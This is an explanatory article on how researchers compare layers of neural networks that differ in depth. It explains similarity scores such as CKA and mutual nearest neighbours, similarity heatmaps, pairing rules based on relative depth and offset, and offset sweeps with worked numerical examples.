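# Comparing neural network layers across models of different depth: offset sweeps, time-shifted alignment and spurious matches

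## What is measured when layers of two models are compared

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Researchers compare the layers of two networks to learn whether separately trained systems process the same input in similar ways, and at what stage the similarity appears. If both networks have the same design, layer 5 of one has an obvious counterpart in layer 5 of the other, but if one has 32 layers and the other has 80, researchers have to search for the layers that correspond. Many search methods treat depth like time, sliding or stretching one model's sequence of layers until it fits the other's. "Time-shifted alignment" refers to this general idea rather than to a specific algorithm.

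Any such search needs a score for how similar two layers are. That score depends on what the researcher records from each layer and which differences the scoring method does not count.

### Activations and the residual stream

A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for one input. A layer of width d has d neurons, so it produces a vector, or list, of d numbers for each input.

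Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer adds to a running total. The model first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. A layer then computes an update for each token position, partly from the vectors at other positions, and adds it:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + u(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, and u(l) is the update that layer l adds. The layer index l is 0 for the embedding output (the looked-up vectors), 1 after the first layer, and L after the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a view of the transformer in which h is a running vector called the residual stream. Since each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it, the vectors after neighbouring layers tend to have much in common even when the layers'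 updates serve quite different functions.

A single input reveals little about a layer, so researchers run n inputs through the model and save one vector per input at every layer. The vectors from one layer, stacked as rows, form a matrix with n rows and d columns. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as this matrix. Row i is the layer's output for input i, and column j holds the responses of neuron j to all n inputs.

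For text, researchers must also decide how to combine or select vectors, because a passage of 200 tokens has 200 residual-stream vectors at each layer. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, keep only the last token's vector, while other researchers average over all tokens. In image networks, a layer often produces a grid of values with several channels. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, flatten that grid into a single vector when they compare different layers.

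### What a score has to ignore

The rows of two activation matrices made in this way correspond, because row i of each belongs to the same input, but the columns do not. If the models have different widths, the matrices have different shapes and cannot be subtracted. Equal widths do not help much, because the order and direction of the axes are largely accidents of training. For example, swapping neurons 3 and 7 of a layer, along with the weights through which the next layer receives them, swaps two columns of the matrix but leaves the network's output unchanged.

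A layer's activations can change by more than a permutation without affecting what the network computes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) writes the next layer as σ(XW + β), where X is the activation matrix, W the weights, β a set of constants and σ a simple nonlinear function. Replacing X with XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW unchanged, so the rest of the network computes the same thing. The matrix A may permute the axes, rotate them, or stretch some of them a thousandfold.

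Raghu and colleagues argued that a score should ignore every invertible linear map A, since a following linear layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues disagreed, proving that a score unaffected by any invertible A gives the same value for every full-rank layer whose width is at least the number of inputs. With n inputs in n or more dimensions, a linear map can carry the points to any other arrangement, so the score cannot distinguish one arrangement from another. They also pointed out that training is sensitive to scale. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, and a score that discards scale misses this similarity. They concluded that a score should ignore only rotation (including permutation and reflection) and multiplication of the whole matrix by one number.

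The theorem settles whether to ignore stretching only when the input set is small. With many inputs, the choice depends on the question. Ignoring stretching is reasonable when asking what a later linear layer could extract, but not when asking whether two models place the same inputs close together. Even rotation sometimes matters. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", a meaning that is lost if the axes are rotated.

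### Three scores

**Linear CKA.** Centered kernel alignment, the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this job, avoids the columns by comparing inputs with inputs. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same n inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The matrix XXᵀ is an n × n table whose entry (a, b) is the dot product of inputs a and b in the first layer, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA measures how well the two tables line up:

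CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the sum of the entrywise products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, so the formula amounts to the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer places four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating all four points by any angle leaves CKA between the old positions X and the new positions Y at 1. Tripling the first coordinate instead lowers CKA to about 0.78, since ‖YᵀX‖² = 6² + 2² = 40 and the norms in the denominator are ‖XᵀX‖ = √8 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √328. The same arithmetic lets directions along which the inputs vary a lot dominate the score, so two layers can differ in many low-variance directions while CKA hardly drops.

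**Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score.** Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) after CKA had shown them only a weak trend between models. For each input i, find the k other inputs closest to it in the first layer, N(i), and the k closest in the second layer, N′(i). The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

score = (1 / nk) · Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)|, summed over all n inputs

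In an invented example with k = 3 and six inputs, the distances from input 1 to inputs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in a layer of model A are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so its nearest neighbours are inputs 2, 3 and 4. In a layer of model B, the distances are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so the nearest neighbours are inputs 2, 4 and 5. Inputs 2 and 4 appear in both sets, which gives input 1 a share of 2/3. Squaring every distance in model B would not change this share, because the distances would stay in the same order.

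Wolfram and Schein compared the nearest neighbours of one web text, a notice about an ice-climbing series, in layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Of the 2,047 other texts in the set, the same three were nearest in both layers, which gives a neighbour score of 1 at k = 3. At k = 10, the layers had seven neighbours in common. The neighbours had no evident connection with climbing, and one was a quiz about a baking programme. Many of them ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, which may be what both layers were responding to. A high neighbour score shows that two layers group inputs alike, but not what they group them by.

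**Held-out error of a linear map.** Here the researcher tries to predict one layer from the other. Using one part of the inputs, find the weight matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y in squared error. Then take inputs that played no part in the fit, with activations X′ and Y′, and compute

error = ‖Y′ − X′W‖² / ‖Y′‖²

after subtracting the column means of the fitting inputs from both matrices. An error of 0 is perfect prediction, 1 is what one gets by always guessing the mean, and a bad fit can go above 1. Kornblith and colleagues used a version without held-out inputs, the share of variance explained on the same data that produced the fit. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, that version can look perfect for pure noise, for the geometric reason given above, so the held-out form is the safer one.

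The linear map is also the only one of the three scores that depends on which layer is used to predict the other. If model B's layer retains only half of the information in model A's, the map from A to B may fit very well while the map from B to A fits poorly. Each pair of layers then has two errors, which a researcher has to combine to get a single figure.

The scores differ in which changes to a layer affect them. In the table, neighbours are determined by cosine distance (based on the angle between two vectors), as in Wolfram and Schein's work, and the linear map is fitted by ordinary least squares on more inputs than there are neurons. The linear map's column covers changes to X, the layer used to predict the other.

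| Change to one layer's activations | Linear CKA | Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | Linear-map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder or rotate the axes | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Multiply everything by one positive number | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Add the same vector to every input | unchanged | can change | unchanged |
| Stretch some axes more than others | can change | can change | unchanged |
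| Rescale each input's vector separately | can change | unchanged | can change |
| Alter all distances but keep their order | can change | unchanged | can change |

The two most popular scores differ in the last row. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that two layers can have identical neighbour sets and still have a CKA below 1. Conversely, if a layer packs some inputs into a tight cluster, tiny movements inside the cluster change which inputs are nearest neighbours but barely affect the large distances or CKA. Both scores have a chance level above 0. For unrelated layers, the neighbour score averages k/(n − 1), and the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs, according to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

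### The similarity matrix

With a score chosen, comparing two whole models is a matter of repetition:

1. Run the same n inputs, in the same order, through model A and model B.
2. At every layer of each model, save one vector per input, which gives one activation matrix per layer.
3. Compute the score between layer i of A and layer j of B, and write it in row i, column j of a new table.
4. Repeat for every i and j, then colour the cells by value.

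The result is the similarity matrix, which is called a heatmap when coloured. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so their matrix has 1,344 cells. Each cell is a single number comparing two layers over the entire input set.

Raghu and colleagues drew early heatmaps of this kind in 2017. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, keeps the directions that account for 99% of each layer's variance, finds the pairs of directions, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly, and averages their correlations. They used it mostly to compare a network with itself. They compared each layer partway through training with each layer at the end, and found that layers near the input converged first.

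In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues extended the heatmap to pairs of different networks and tested it. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights and measured how often the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, their linear-regression score 45.4%, and the better of two SVCCA variants 15.1%. These figures did much to make CKA the usual choice, though they come from one small ten-layer design. On transformers, in the same paper, every score did reasonably well, and a variant of the older correlation methods did slightly better than linear CKA. The test also assumes that layers in the same position should match. That is plausible for copies of one architecture, but Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, stress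 that no general ground truth for similarity exists. The test also can't be applied directly to models of different depth, because their layers don't have corresponding positions.

Two quantities, relative depth and offset, locate a cell in the matrix. Relative depth is the layer index divided by the model's number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 and layer 21 of 42 are both at 0.5. The offset k is the number of layers by which model B is shifted, so layer i of A is compared with layer i + k of B. (This k is unrelated to the one in "k nearest neighbours".) Wolfram and Schein's pair, layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma, has offset 10 and relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48. They also compared layer 30 with layer 40 for the same text and found six of ten neighbours in common. That pair also has offset 10, but its relative depths are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.95. One text is not enough to tell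 whether a constant offset or a constant relative depth describes these models better. Over whole matrices, Wolfram and Schein found the best matches close to equal relative depth.

The sketches below show four idealised patterns for a model A with six layers (rows, from the top) and a model B with eight (columns, from the left). A # marks a high score.

```
offset 0      offset 2      bent band     uniform block
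#.......      ..#.....      #.......      #.......
.#......      ...#....      .#......      .#......
..#.....      ....#...      ..##....      ..#.....
...#....      .....#..      ....##..      ...#####
....#...      ......#.      ......#.      ...#####
.....#..      .......#      .......#      ...#####
```

A diagonal at offset 0 means that layers with equal indices match and that B's last two layers have no counterpart. If the scores off the diagonal, shown as dots, were as high as those on it, the matrix would show that the models are alike but not which layers correspond.

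In the shifted diagonal, B uses two layers for something that A either does not do or does before its first layer ends, and after that the two models match layer for layer. A match at equal relative depth, by contrast, runs in a straight line from corner to corner, and its offset grows with depth if the models have different numbers of layers. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the offset would be 5 layers at the midpoint and 10 at the end.

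A bent band has no single offset or slope. Wolfram and Schein's matrix comparing Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) with Mistral-7B (32 layers) has a band that bends. The early layers match almost one to one, then a long run of middle layers in the larger model corresponds to a short run in the smaller. Real bands are also thicker than the one in the sketch, partly because each model's residual stream carries over so much from one layer to the next.

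The late layers of those two models mostly resemble one another, and there the band fades into something closer to a uniform block. Kornblith and colleagues found a clearer block when they compared an image classifier with itself. They had deepened the network by repeating its layers eight times, and more than half of it was very similar to its last layer. To check this without CKA, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little. Inside a block, every layer still has a highest-scoring match, but that score may be only a few thousandths above the next, and a different sample of inputs could change which layer scores highest.

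## Why equal layer numbers can mislead

The simplest way to compare two models is to pair layers with the same number, which uses only the offset-0 cells of the similarity matrix. If the models differ in depth, this can lead to two errors. The comparison can show a false difference by missing a computation that both models do, but at different layer numbers. It can also show a false similarity between layers that are not counterparts, because a layer's residual stream is very similar to those of neighboring layers.

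### False differences

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 language models, which come in several depths. They computed the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the residual stream. A negative value means that the layer erases part of what the stream already holds, and a positive value means that it strengthens what is there. In all the models, a run of erasing layers gives way to strengthening ones. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, this change came at layer 17 of 28 in the instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, layer 28 of 48 in the 14-billion model and layer 44 of 64 in the 32-billion model.

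Suppose a researcher compares the two larger models at layer 35. The 48-layer model has already changed to strengthening, at layer 28, but the 64-layer model doesn't change until layer 44. The researcher might conclude that the models work differently, although both go through the same change, at relative depths of 0.58 and 0.69.

Layer numbers in two papers can also differ by one only because the papers count layers differently. Hu and colleagues call the first layer 0, so the layers numbered 17, 28 and 44 above, counting from 1, are 16, 27 and 43 in their table. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) lists the 28-layer Qwen model with 29 layers, apparently by counting the embedding output as a layer.

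Equal layer numbers can mislead even when a network is compared with itself. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models images of the same astronomical objects from two surveys, and compared every layer's output for one survey with every layer's output for the other. The highest score usually came from two layers with equal or nearly equal numbers. However, exactly equal numbers were much more common when the second set of images came from the ground-based Legacy Surveys than when it came from the James Webb Space Telescope. The depth at which a network reaches a given stage of processing can therefore depend on the input as well as the architecture.

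### False similarities

A wrong pair of layers can score well if the wrong layer is similar to the right one. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables. For any three tables, the angle between the first and third is at most the angle between the first and second plus the angle between the second and third. Suppose layer 10 of model A corresponds to layer 13 of model B, with a CKA of 0.90 (26 degrees), and layers 13 and 14 of model B have a CKA of 0.99 (8 degrees). Then layer 10 of A and layer 14 of B are at most 34 degrees apart, so their CKA is at least 0.83. A researcher who compared only layers 10 and 14 would see a high score and have no reason to suspect that layer 13 is a better match.

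Real residual streams do change this slowly. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the vectors after neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-70B often have a cosine similarity close to 1. They attribute this to transformer vectors crowding into a narrow range of directions, so the similarity makes each layer seem to do less than it does. Linear CKA removes some of this effect by subtracting each column's mean.

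The problem is likely to grow with depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream vector in Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models. In the 410-million-parameter model, most middle layers turned it by roughly 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. Across the family, the average turn per middle layer was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. A model twice as deep would therefore turn the vector by about 13 degrees per layer, and being one layer off would change the score even less.

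### Three fixed rules

Researchers who do not want to search for the best match can choose pairs by a fixed rule. Let model A have L(A) layers and model B have L(B). For layer i of A, the three common rules select these layers of B:

- **Same index:** j = i.
- **Same relative depth:** j = i × L(B) / L(A), rounded to a whole layer.
- **Counting back from the output:** j = L(B) − (L(A) − i), so that both layers are equally far from the end.

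Each rule makes sense under a different assumption about what a deeper model does with its extra layers. Pairing by index is right if the deeper model does everything the shallower one does, in the same layers, and then does extra work in the remaining layers. Counting back from the final layer is right if the extra work comes before the shared processing. Equal relative depth is right if the deeper model spreads the whole process evenly over more layers. It is the only rule of the three that pairs both the embedding outputs and the final layers when the depths differ.

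Wolfram and Schein's example with one web text, from Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers), shows how far apart the rules can be:

| Rule | Gemma layer for Llama layer 10 | Gemma layer for Llama layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Same index | 10 | 30 |
| Same relative depth | 13 | 39 |
| Counting back from the output | 20 | 40 |

Wolfram and Schein compared Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 20, and layer 30 with layer 40. In each pair, the two layers are the same number of layers from the output. Yet Wolfram and Schein describe the general pattern as proportional, using the phrase "30% of the way through", which would match Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13.

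This is not a contradiction, because the two pairs were chosen as illustrations and are not reported as the best matches for either layer. Two unrelated layers would share on average only about 0.05 neighbours out of ten, so the seven that layers 10 and 20 share are far above chance. But layer 13 might have shared as many with Llama's layer 10, or more. The example shows that two layers at different indices can be very similar, but it is not enough to choose between the rules.

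Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts through each of 24 open models from five developers, with between 16 and 80 layers. For every pair of models, they computed the full similarity matrix, scoring each layer of one against each layer of the other with the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score (k = 10). Then, for each layer of one model, they found the most similar layer of the other and plotted its depth. Their main result is that the best matches fell at roughly proportional depths, and they write that no pair of models departed far from this. The best scores in the middle of the networks were about as high as those at either end.

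This is good evidence that relative depth is a better first guess than same index, but weaker evidence that it is accurate to within a few layers. The significance test, for example, compares the average score inside a band of layers with the average outside it, and the band runs between the layers picked by the same-index and counting-back rules. For Llama's layer 10, the band covers Gemma's layers 10 to 20, so all three rules would pass. The collection also includes several models alongside their own instruction-tuned versions. These pairs have the same depth and a common origin, so their layers should match under any rule.

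The largest visible departure from proportional depth is the bent band between Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers). Their early layers match almost one to one, but their middle layers do not. Wolfram and Schein remark that the first 15 to 20 layers of language models generally match this way. If that holds for this pair, Mistral's layer 15 matches Llama's layer 15, whereas equal relative depth would pair it with layer 37 or 38, more than 20 layers too late. This seems hard to reconcile with their statement about proportional depths, unless the pair's one-to-one stretch is short.

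Wolfram and Schein raise the possibility that models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers do more abstract and optional work, which a small model can compress. If so, the same-index rule would be the best of the three near the input and a poor one in later layers.

### Does a deeper model stretch out the same computation?

Csordás and colleagues asked how well one model's layers predict another's, and drew a stronger conclusion than Wolfram and Schein. They used the Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, which have 28 and 48 layers respectively. For each pairing of a layer in the smaller model with a layer in the larger one, they trained a linear map from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger model's. Training all 1,344 maps (28 × 48) took 80 GPU-days.

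They required both models to split text into the same tokens, so that each vector in one has a partner in the other. They also wanted independently trained models, since a model trained to imitate another might match it for that reason alone. With the smaller model as A and the larger as B, the error of the map f from layer i to layer j is

error(i, j) = ‖h_B(j) − f(h_A(i))‖ / ‖h_B(j)‖

Unlike the held-out error described earlier, this error uses unsquared lengths and does not subtract the mean. The description of the experiment doesn't identify the texts used to fit the maps or mention a separate test set.

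Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the larger model used its extra depth for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should be hard to predict from the smaller model, and the number of predictable layers should be close to 28. Instead, they found the lowest errors along a diagonal, between layers at the same relative depth, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They concluded that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one, taking smaller steps towards the same result.

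The diagonal itself is fairly convincing evidence that the layers correspond. The missing mean subtraction can't easily explain why the best predictor gets deeper as the target does, because the denominator for any one layer of the larger model is the same whichever layer of the smaller model is the predictor. But the result comes from a single pair of models from one developer, and Csordás and colleagues say it needs checking on other and deeper models.

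It is harder to defend the inference that models with matching layers perform the same computation. A linear map captures information that one vector contains about another, regardless of how each model arrived at it. Suppose one model has memorised the sum of two small numbers while another adds them digit by digit. Once both residual streams contain the answer, a linear map may well convert one into the other, even though the models reached the answer in different ways.

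The inference is weaker still because the residual stream is a running total. If a layer of the larger model adds an update one tenth as long as the vector it joins, and at right angles to it, a map that predicts everything except the update will have an error of only about 0.1. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-70B the updates become much smaller relative to the stream in the second half of the network, so a map could miss new computation there and still have a small error. Their argument relies on where the errors are lowest, but ruling out new computation would require examining what the maps failed to predict.

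Comparing updates instead of running totals would be a more direct test. Duraphe and colleagues compared both in their astronomical models. In a substantial minority of cases, the update from a single block of layers matched across surveys better than any layer's full output did. The best-matching update also usually came before the best-matching output, so the layer at which two residual streams look most alike may come after the layer that made them alike.

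They also tested whether similar layers are interchangeable. For 31 models whose final layers grouped objects alike in two surveys, they fitted a linear predictor of redshift, a measure of how far an object's light has stretched on its way to Earth. Within one survey, the predictor explained about half of the variance on average. For every model, it did worse on the other survey than guessing the mean. This shows that two spaces can have similar geometry but store information along different directions. It doesn't refute the result of Csordás and colleagues, because their maps could correct for a rotation between two spaces, which a predictor reused unchanged cannot do.

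Work from 2026 supports parts of the stretching account and contradicts others. Liu and colleagues reasoned that if deeper models used their layers compositionally, building each level of abstraction on the one before, then models of different depth would have similar early layers at equal indices, and the deeper model would add new layers on top. They found instead that each middle layer changes the residual stream less as depth increases, which fits relative depth better. The first and last layers were exceptions. They rotated the residual stream by large angles that were about the same at every depth, so each may have a distinct function. Those layers would be better matched by counting from the nearest end of the model.

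Liu and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the middle layers trace one smooth path in finer steps. On a smooth path, successive updates should point in similar directions, and in Pythia they mostly did not. The researchers argue that many middle layers behave like an ensemble, each making a similar correction with its own random error, so that extra layers help by averaging out the errors. They found some support for this by training small networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When the 128-layer network's layers were unrelated to one another, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the imitator's depth, roughly as it does in language models. The loss eventually fell faster than that when the layers formed a smooth path.

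If they are right, a diagonal could appear without any shared sequence of stages. If every middle layer added roughly the same correction, scaled to the depth of the model, two models' residual streams would be most alike at equal relative depth. Layer 14 of a 28-layer model would match layer 24 of a 48-layer model only because both models had made about half of the total correction by that point.

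*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) raises the opposite objection, arguing that deep models do more than accumulate independent refinements. The paper tests for effects that adjacent layers produce only together by removing them in groups. This coordination develops during training and contributes substantially to the output, so two models with the same number of layers may differ in how much of their depth they use. However, removing layers puts a network into states that never occur in normal use, and the experiments mostly leave out coordination between distant layers.

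The clearest evidence that deeper models stretch the same computation over more layers comes from a setting where the required computation is known. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages with a four-level grammar. The optimal method for predicting the next token takes seven successive steps, from the tokens up to the abstract levels of the grammar and back down. A sentence and its translation should therefore look most alike in the middle layers, where the model represents what the languages have in common, and the trained transformers showed this pattern. With seven or more layers, the pattern kept its shape, and additional layers only stretched it. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) reports a similar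 result for real language models, in which a learned map spreads single layers of shallower models over several consecutive layers of deeper ones.

The grammar of the artificial languages also allows a five-step shortcut, in which the way up is the same but the way down happens in one final update. Doshi and colleagues found transformers consistent with either method, depending on the amount of training data and how often sentences mixed the two languages. If two transformers of equal depth used different methods, their layers would match in both index and relative depth, but the gradual descent in one would have no counterpart in the other.

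### Where equal relative depth fails

How well relative depth matches layers across models can depend on which event is used to align them. In Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag, the change from erasing to strengthening occurs within a fairly narrow range of relative depths, from 0.58 to 0.69. Hu and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an earlier residual stream to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. They recorded the layer at which the gap between this early prediction and the final one fell below half its maximum. This happened at relative depth 0.79 in the 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 0.95 in the 64-layer model. Matching by relative depth pairs layer 22 of the first model with layer 50 of the second, but the event occurs at layer 61 in the second model. Hu and colleagues caution that their logit-lens measures are somewhat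 unstable, so the 11-layer gap is a rough figure.

Models from one family can also organise their depth differently. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the Qwen 3 models, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions behaved much like Llama, with early layers building on one another's results and later layers having little effect on future tokens. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the early layers seemed to work independently. The model combined information from earlier tokens only from about layer 40, much of it in a single layer. A proportional rule would therefore pair early layers that build on one another in the smaller models with early layers that only gather information in the larger one.

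Equal layer numbers can correspond even less when the models have different architectures. Gabriel and colleagues compared four transformers with Mamba, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token. In the transformers' middle layers, two directions accounted for at least 98% of the variation between inputs. In Mamba, two directions accounted for only 10 to 20% in the middle layers and did not reach 56% until the last layer. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that pairing layer k of one model with layer k of another "is not meaningful", and compared all five models at equal relative depths instead.

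Even then the agreement was uneven. Gabriel and colleagues correlated the models' tables of distances between inputs. The correlation was at least 0.90 at the embedding output, where inputs that share words look alike in any model. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle and rose to about 0.65 at the final layer. Wolfram and Schein found no such dip, possibly because they matched each layer with its best partner, while Gabriel and colleagues fixed the pairs in advance. Part of the dip could therefore come from mismatched layers rather than a real difference between the models. The studies also used different scores and different ways of reducing a text to one vector, and Gabriel and colleagues used only a few hundred short inputs, which they wrote themselves.

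Relative depth remains convenient for combining many models in one graph. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), for instance, divides each layer index by the model's highest index, interpolates every depth profile onto a grid of 50 points and averages the results across models. This works well if the profiles rise and fall at the same relative depths. If one model has a sharp peak at 0.4 and another has an equally sharp one at 0.6, the average has two peaks of half the height, which matches neither model's profile.

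## Sweeping offsets and stretching depth to find matching layers

A researcher can pair layers by a fixed rule, chosen before looking at any scores, or search the similarity matrix for the pairing that fits best. The most rigid search assumes that the two models match layer for layer and looks only for where the match begins. More flexible searches let the correspondence stretch, so that two or three layers of model B can match one layer of model A.

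The following invented example will serve for all of them. Model A has 4 layers, model B has 6, and their similarity matrix S is:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

### The offset sweep

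An offset sweep gives every offset k one score, the average similarity between layer i of A and layer i + k of B:

m(k) = (1 / n(k)) · Σ S(i, i + k)

The sum covers every layer i of A for which B has a layer i + k, and n(k) is the number of such layers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a range of offsets and the smallest number of pairs that an average may rest on.
2. For each k in the range, average the cells S(i, i + k).
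3. Plot m(k) against k.
4. Find the k with the highest average, and see how quickly the curve falls on either side of it.

In the invented example, the sweep gives:

| Offset k | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average similarity | 0.250 | 0.367 | 0.575 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

The column for offset 0 corresponds to the same-index rule. The best single offset is +1, which pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and so on.

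The offset sweep is very similar to lagged cross-correlation, which statisticians use on time series, but with depth in place of time. To estimate how long a river takes to respond to rain, for example, one can slide the hourly record of the water level along the record of rainfall and find the delay at which they agree best. The main difference is that a time series has one number per moment, while a layer has a matrix of activations, so one has to score each pair of layers, with CKA for example, before the sliding starts. If S(i, j) were a product f(i) · g(j) of one number per layer, the sum along a diagonal of S would be the cross-correlation of f and g at that offset.

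The number of layer pairs in each average depends on the offset. Model B has two more layers than model A, so every layer of A has a partner at offsets 0, +1 and +2. Each step beyond that range removes a pair, and offset +5 compares only A1 with B6. An average over so few pairs can easily be extreme. If A1 and B6 happened to score 0.80, offset +5 would have the highest average, and the sweep would match the first layer of one model with the last layer of the other. Researchers therefore need to set a minimum number of pairs. Requiring three would limit this sweep to offsets from −1 to +3. They should choose the minimum before seeing the curve, because lowering it admits more offsets that could have the highest average by chance.

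The width of the peak matters as well as its position. The average at offset +2 is only 0.05 below the average at +1, so the sweep barely separates the two. A peak can be broad because neighbouring layers resemble each other, which raises the averages on both sides of the right offset. It can also be broad because the right offset changes with depth, so that every average mixes good matches with poor ones. The rows of the matrix show that the right offset does change here, since A1 scores highest at offset 0, A2 at +1, and both A3 and A4 at +2.

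### Why one offset cannot fit a stretched correspondence

If two models match at equal relative depth, the offset that layer i of A needs is

k(i) = i × (L(B) / L(A) − 1)

If matching layers sit at the same relative depth, the offset between them grows steadily from almost nothing at the first layer to L(B) − L(A) at the last. For the two Qwen 2.5 models that Csordás and colleagues compared, with 28 and 48 layers, it would grow from less than 1 to 20. The best compromise, an offset of about 10, would be wrong by nine or ten layers at each end. Each diagonal in the sweep would cross the band of high scores at one place and miss it elsewhere, so the resulting curve would be low and flat, and a researcher might conclude that the models have little in common. Any peak in the curve could mark the depth at which the band is thickest.

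In the invented example, matching layers by relative depth puts A's layers at positions 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 in B. Rounding the fractional positions down gives an average of 0.725 and rounding them up gives 0.700, both better than any single offset.

Researchers can combine the two ideas by resampling both models onto a common depth grid and then sweeping offsets measured in fractions of total depth. A grid with points at relative depths 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 leaves A unchanged but requires scores for B at positions 1.5 and 4.5, which are found by averaging the two neighbouring cells. For instance, the score of A1 at position 1.5 is 0.70, the average of 0.80 and 0.60. The sweep over this grid gives 0.713 at zero shift, 0.467 with B one grid step deeper and 0.517 with B one step shallower, a much sharper peak than before. However, B has no layer 1.5 or 4.5, so the interpolated scores are not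 the scores of real layers.

Pooling is an alternative to interpolation. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to recognise language models from their weights. The method divides each model's layers into eight consecutive groups of about equal size and averages the features in each group, so every model has eight rows regardless of its depth. Averaging loses resolution. In an 80-layer model, each group contains ten layers, so a mismatch of four or five layers could go undetected.

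A common grid corrects only a uniform stretch, so the bent band between Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B would stay bent. No shift would straighten it either.

### Offsets in published work

Few published studies use a pure offset sweep, which takes one average per offset and reads the peak from the curve. The closest are two 2026 papers that estimate a separate offset for each layer. Both compare a language model with added memory to a baseline without it.

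*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that retrieves stored vectors for short sequences of tokens. An ordinary model may need several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person. If a lookup supplies this directly, early layers of a model with Engram should resemble later layers of a baseline without it. To test this, the researchers ran 27-billion-parameter versions of both models on texts containing named entities, kept the vector at each entity's last token, and computed CKA between every pair of layers. For each Engram layer, they averaged the indices of the five most similar baseline layers, giving more weight to higher scores. Layer 5 of the Engram model corresponded to about layer 12 of the baseline, an offset of about +7.

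Averaging the indices of the five most similar layers is less sensitive to noise than taking the single best layer, but it biases the estimated offset near the ends of the network. If a model were compared with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, whose average index is 3. The method would then give an offset of +2 instead of 0, and near the output the offset would be too low. This bias cannot explain the +7 at layer 5, because there is room there for two layers on each side of the correct match.

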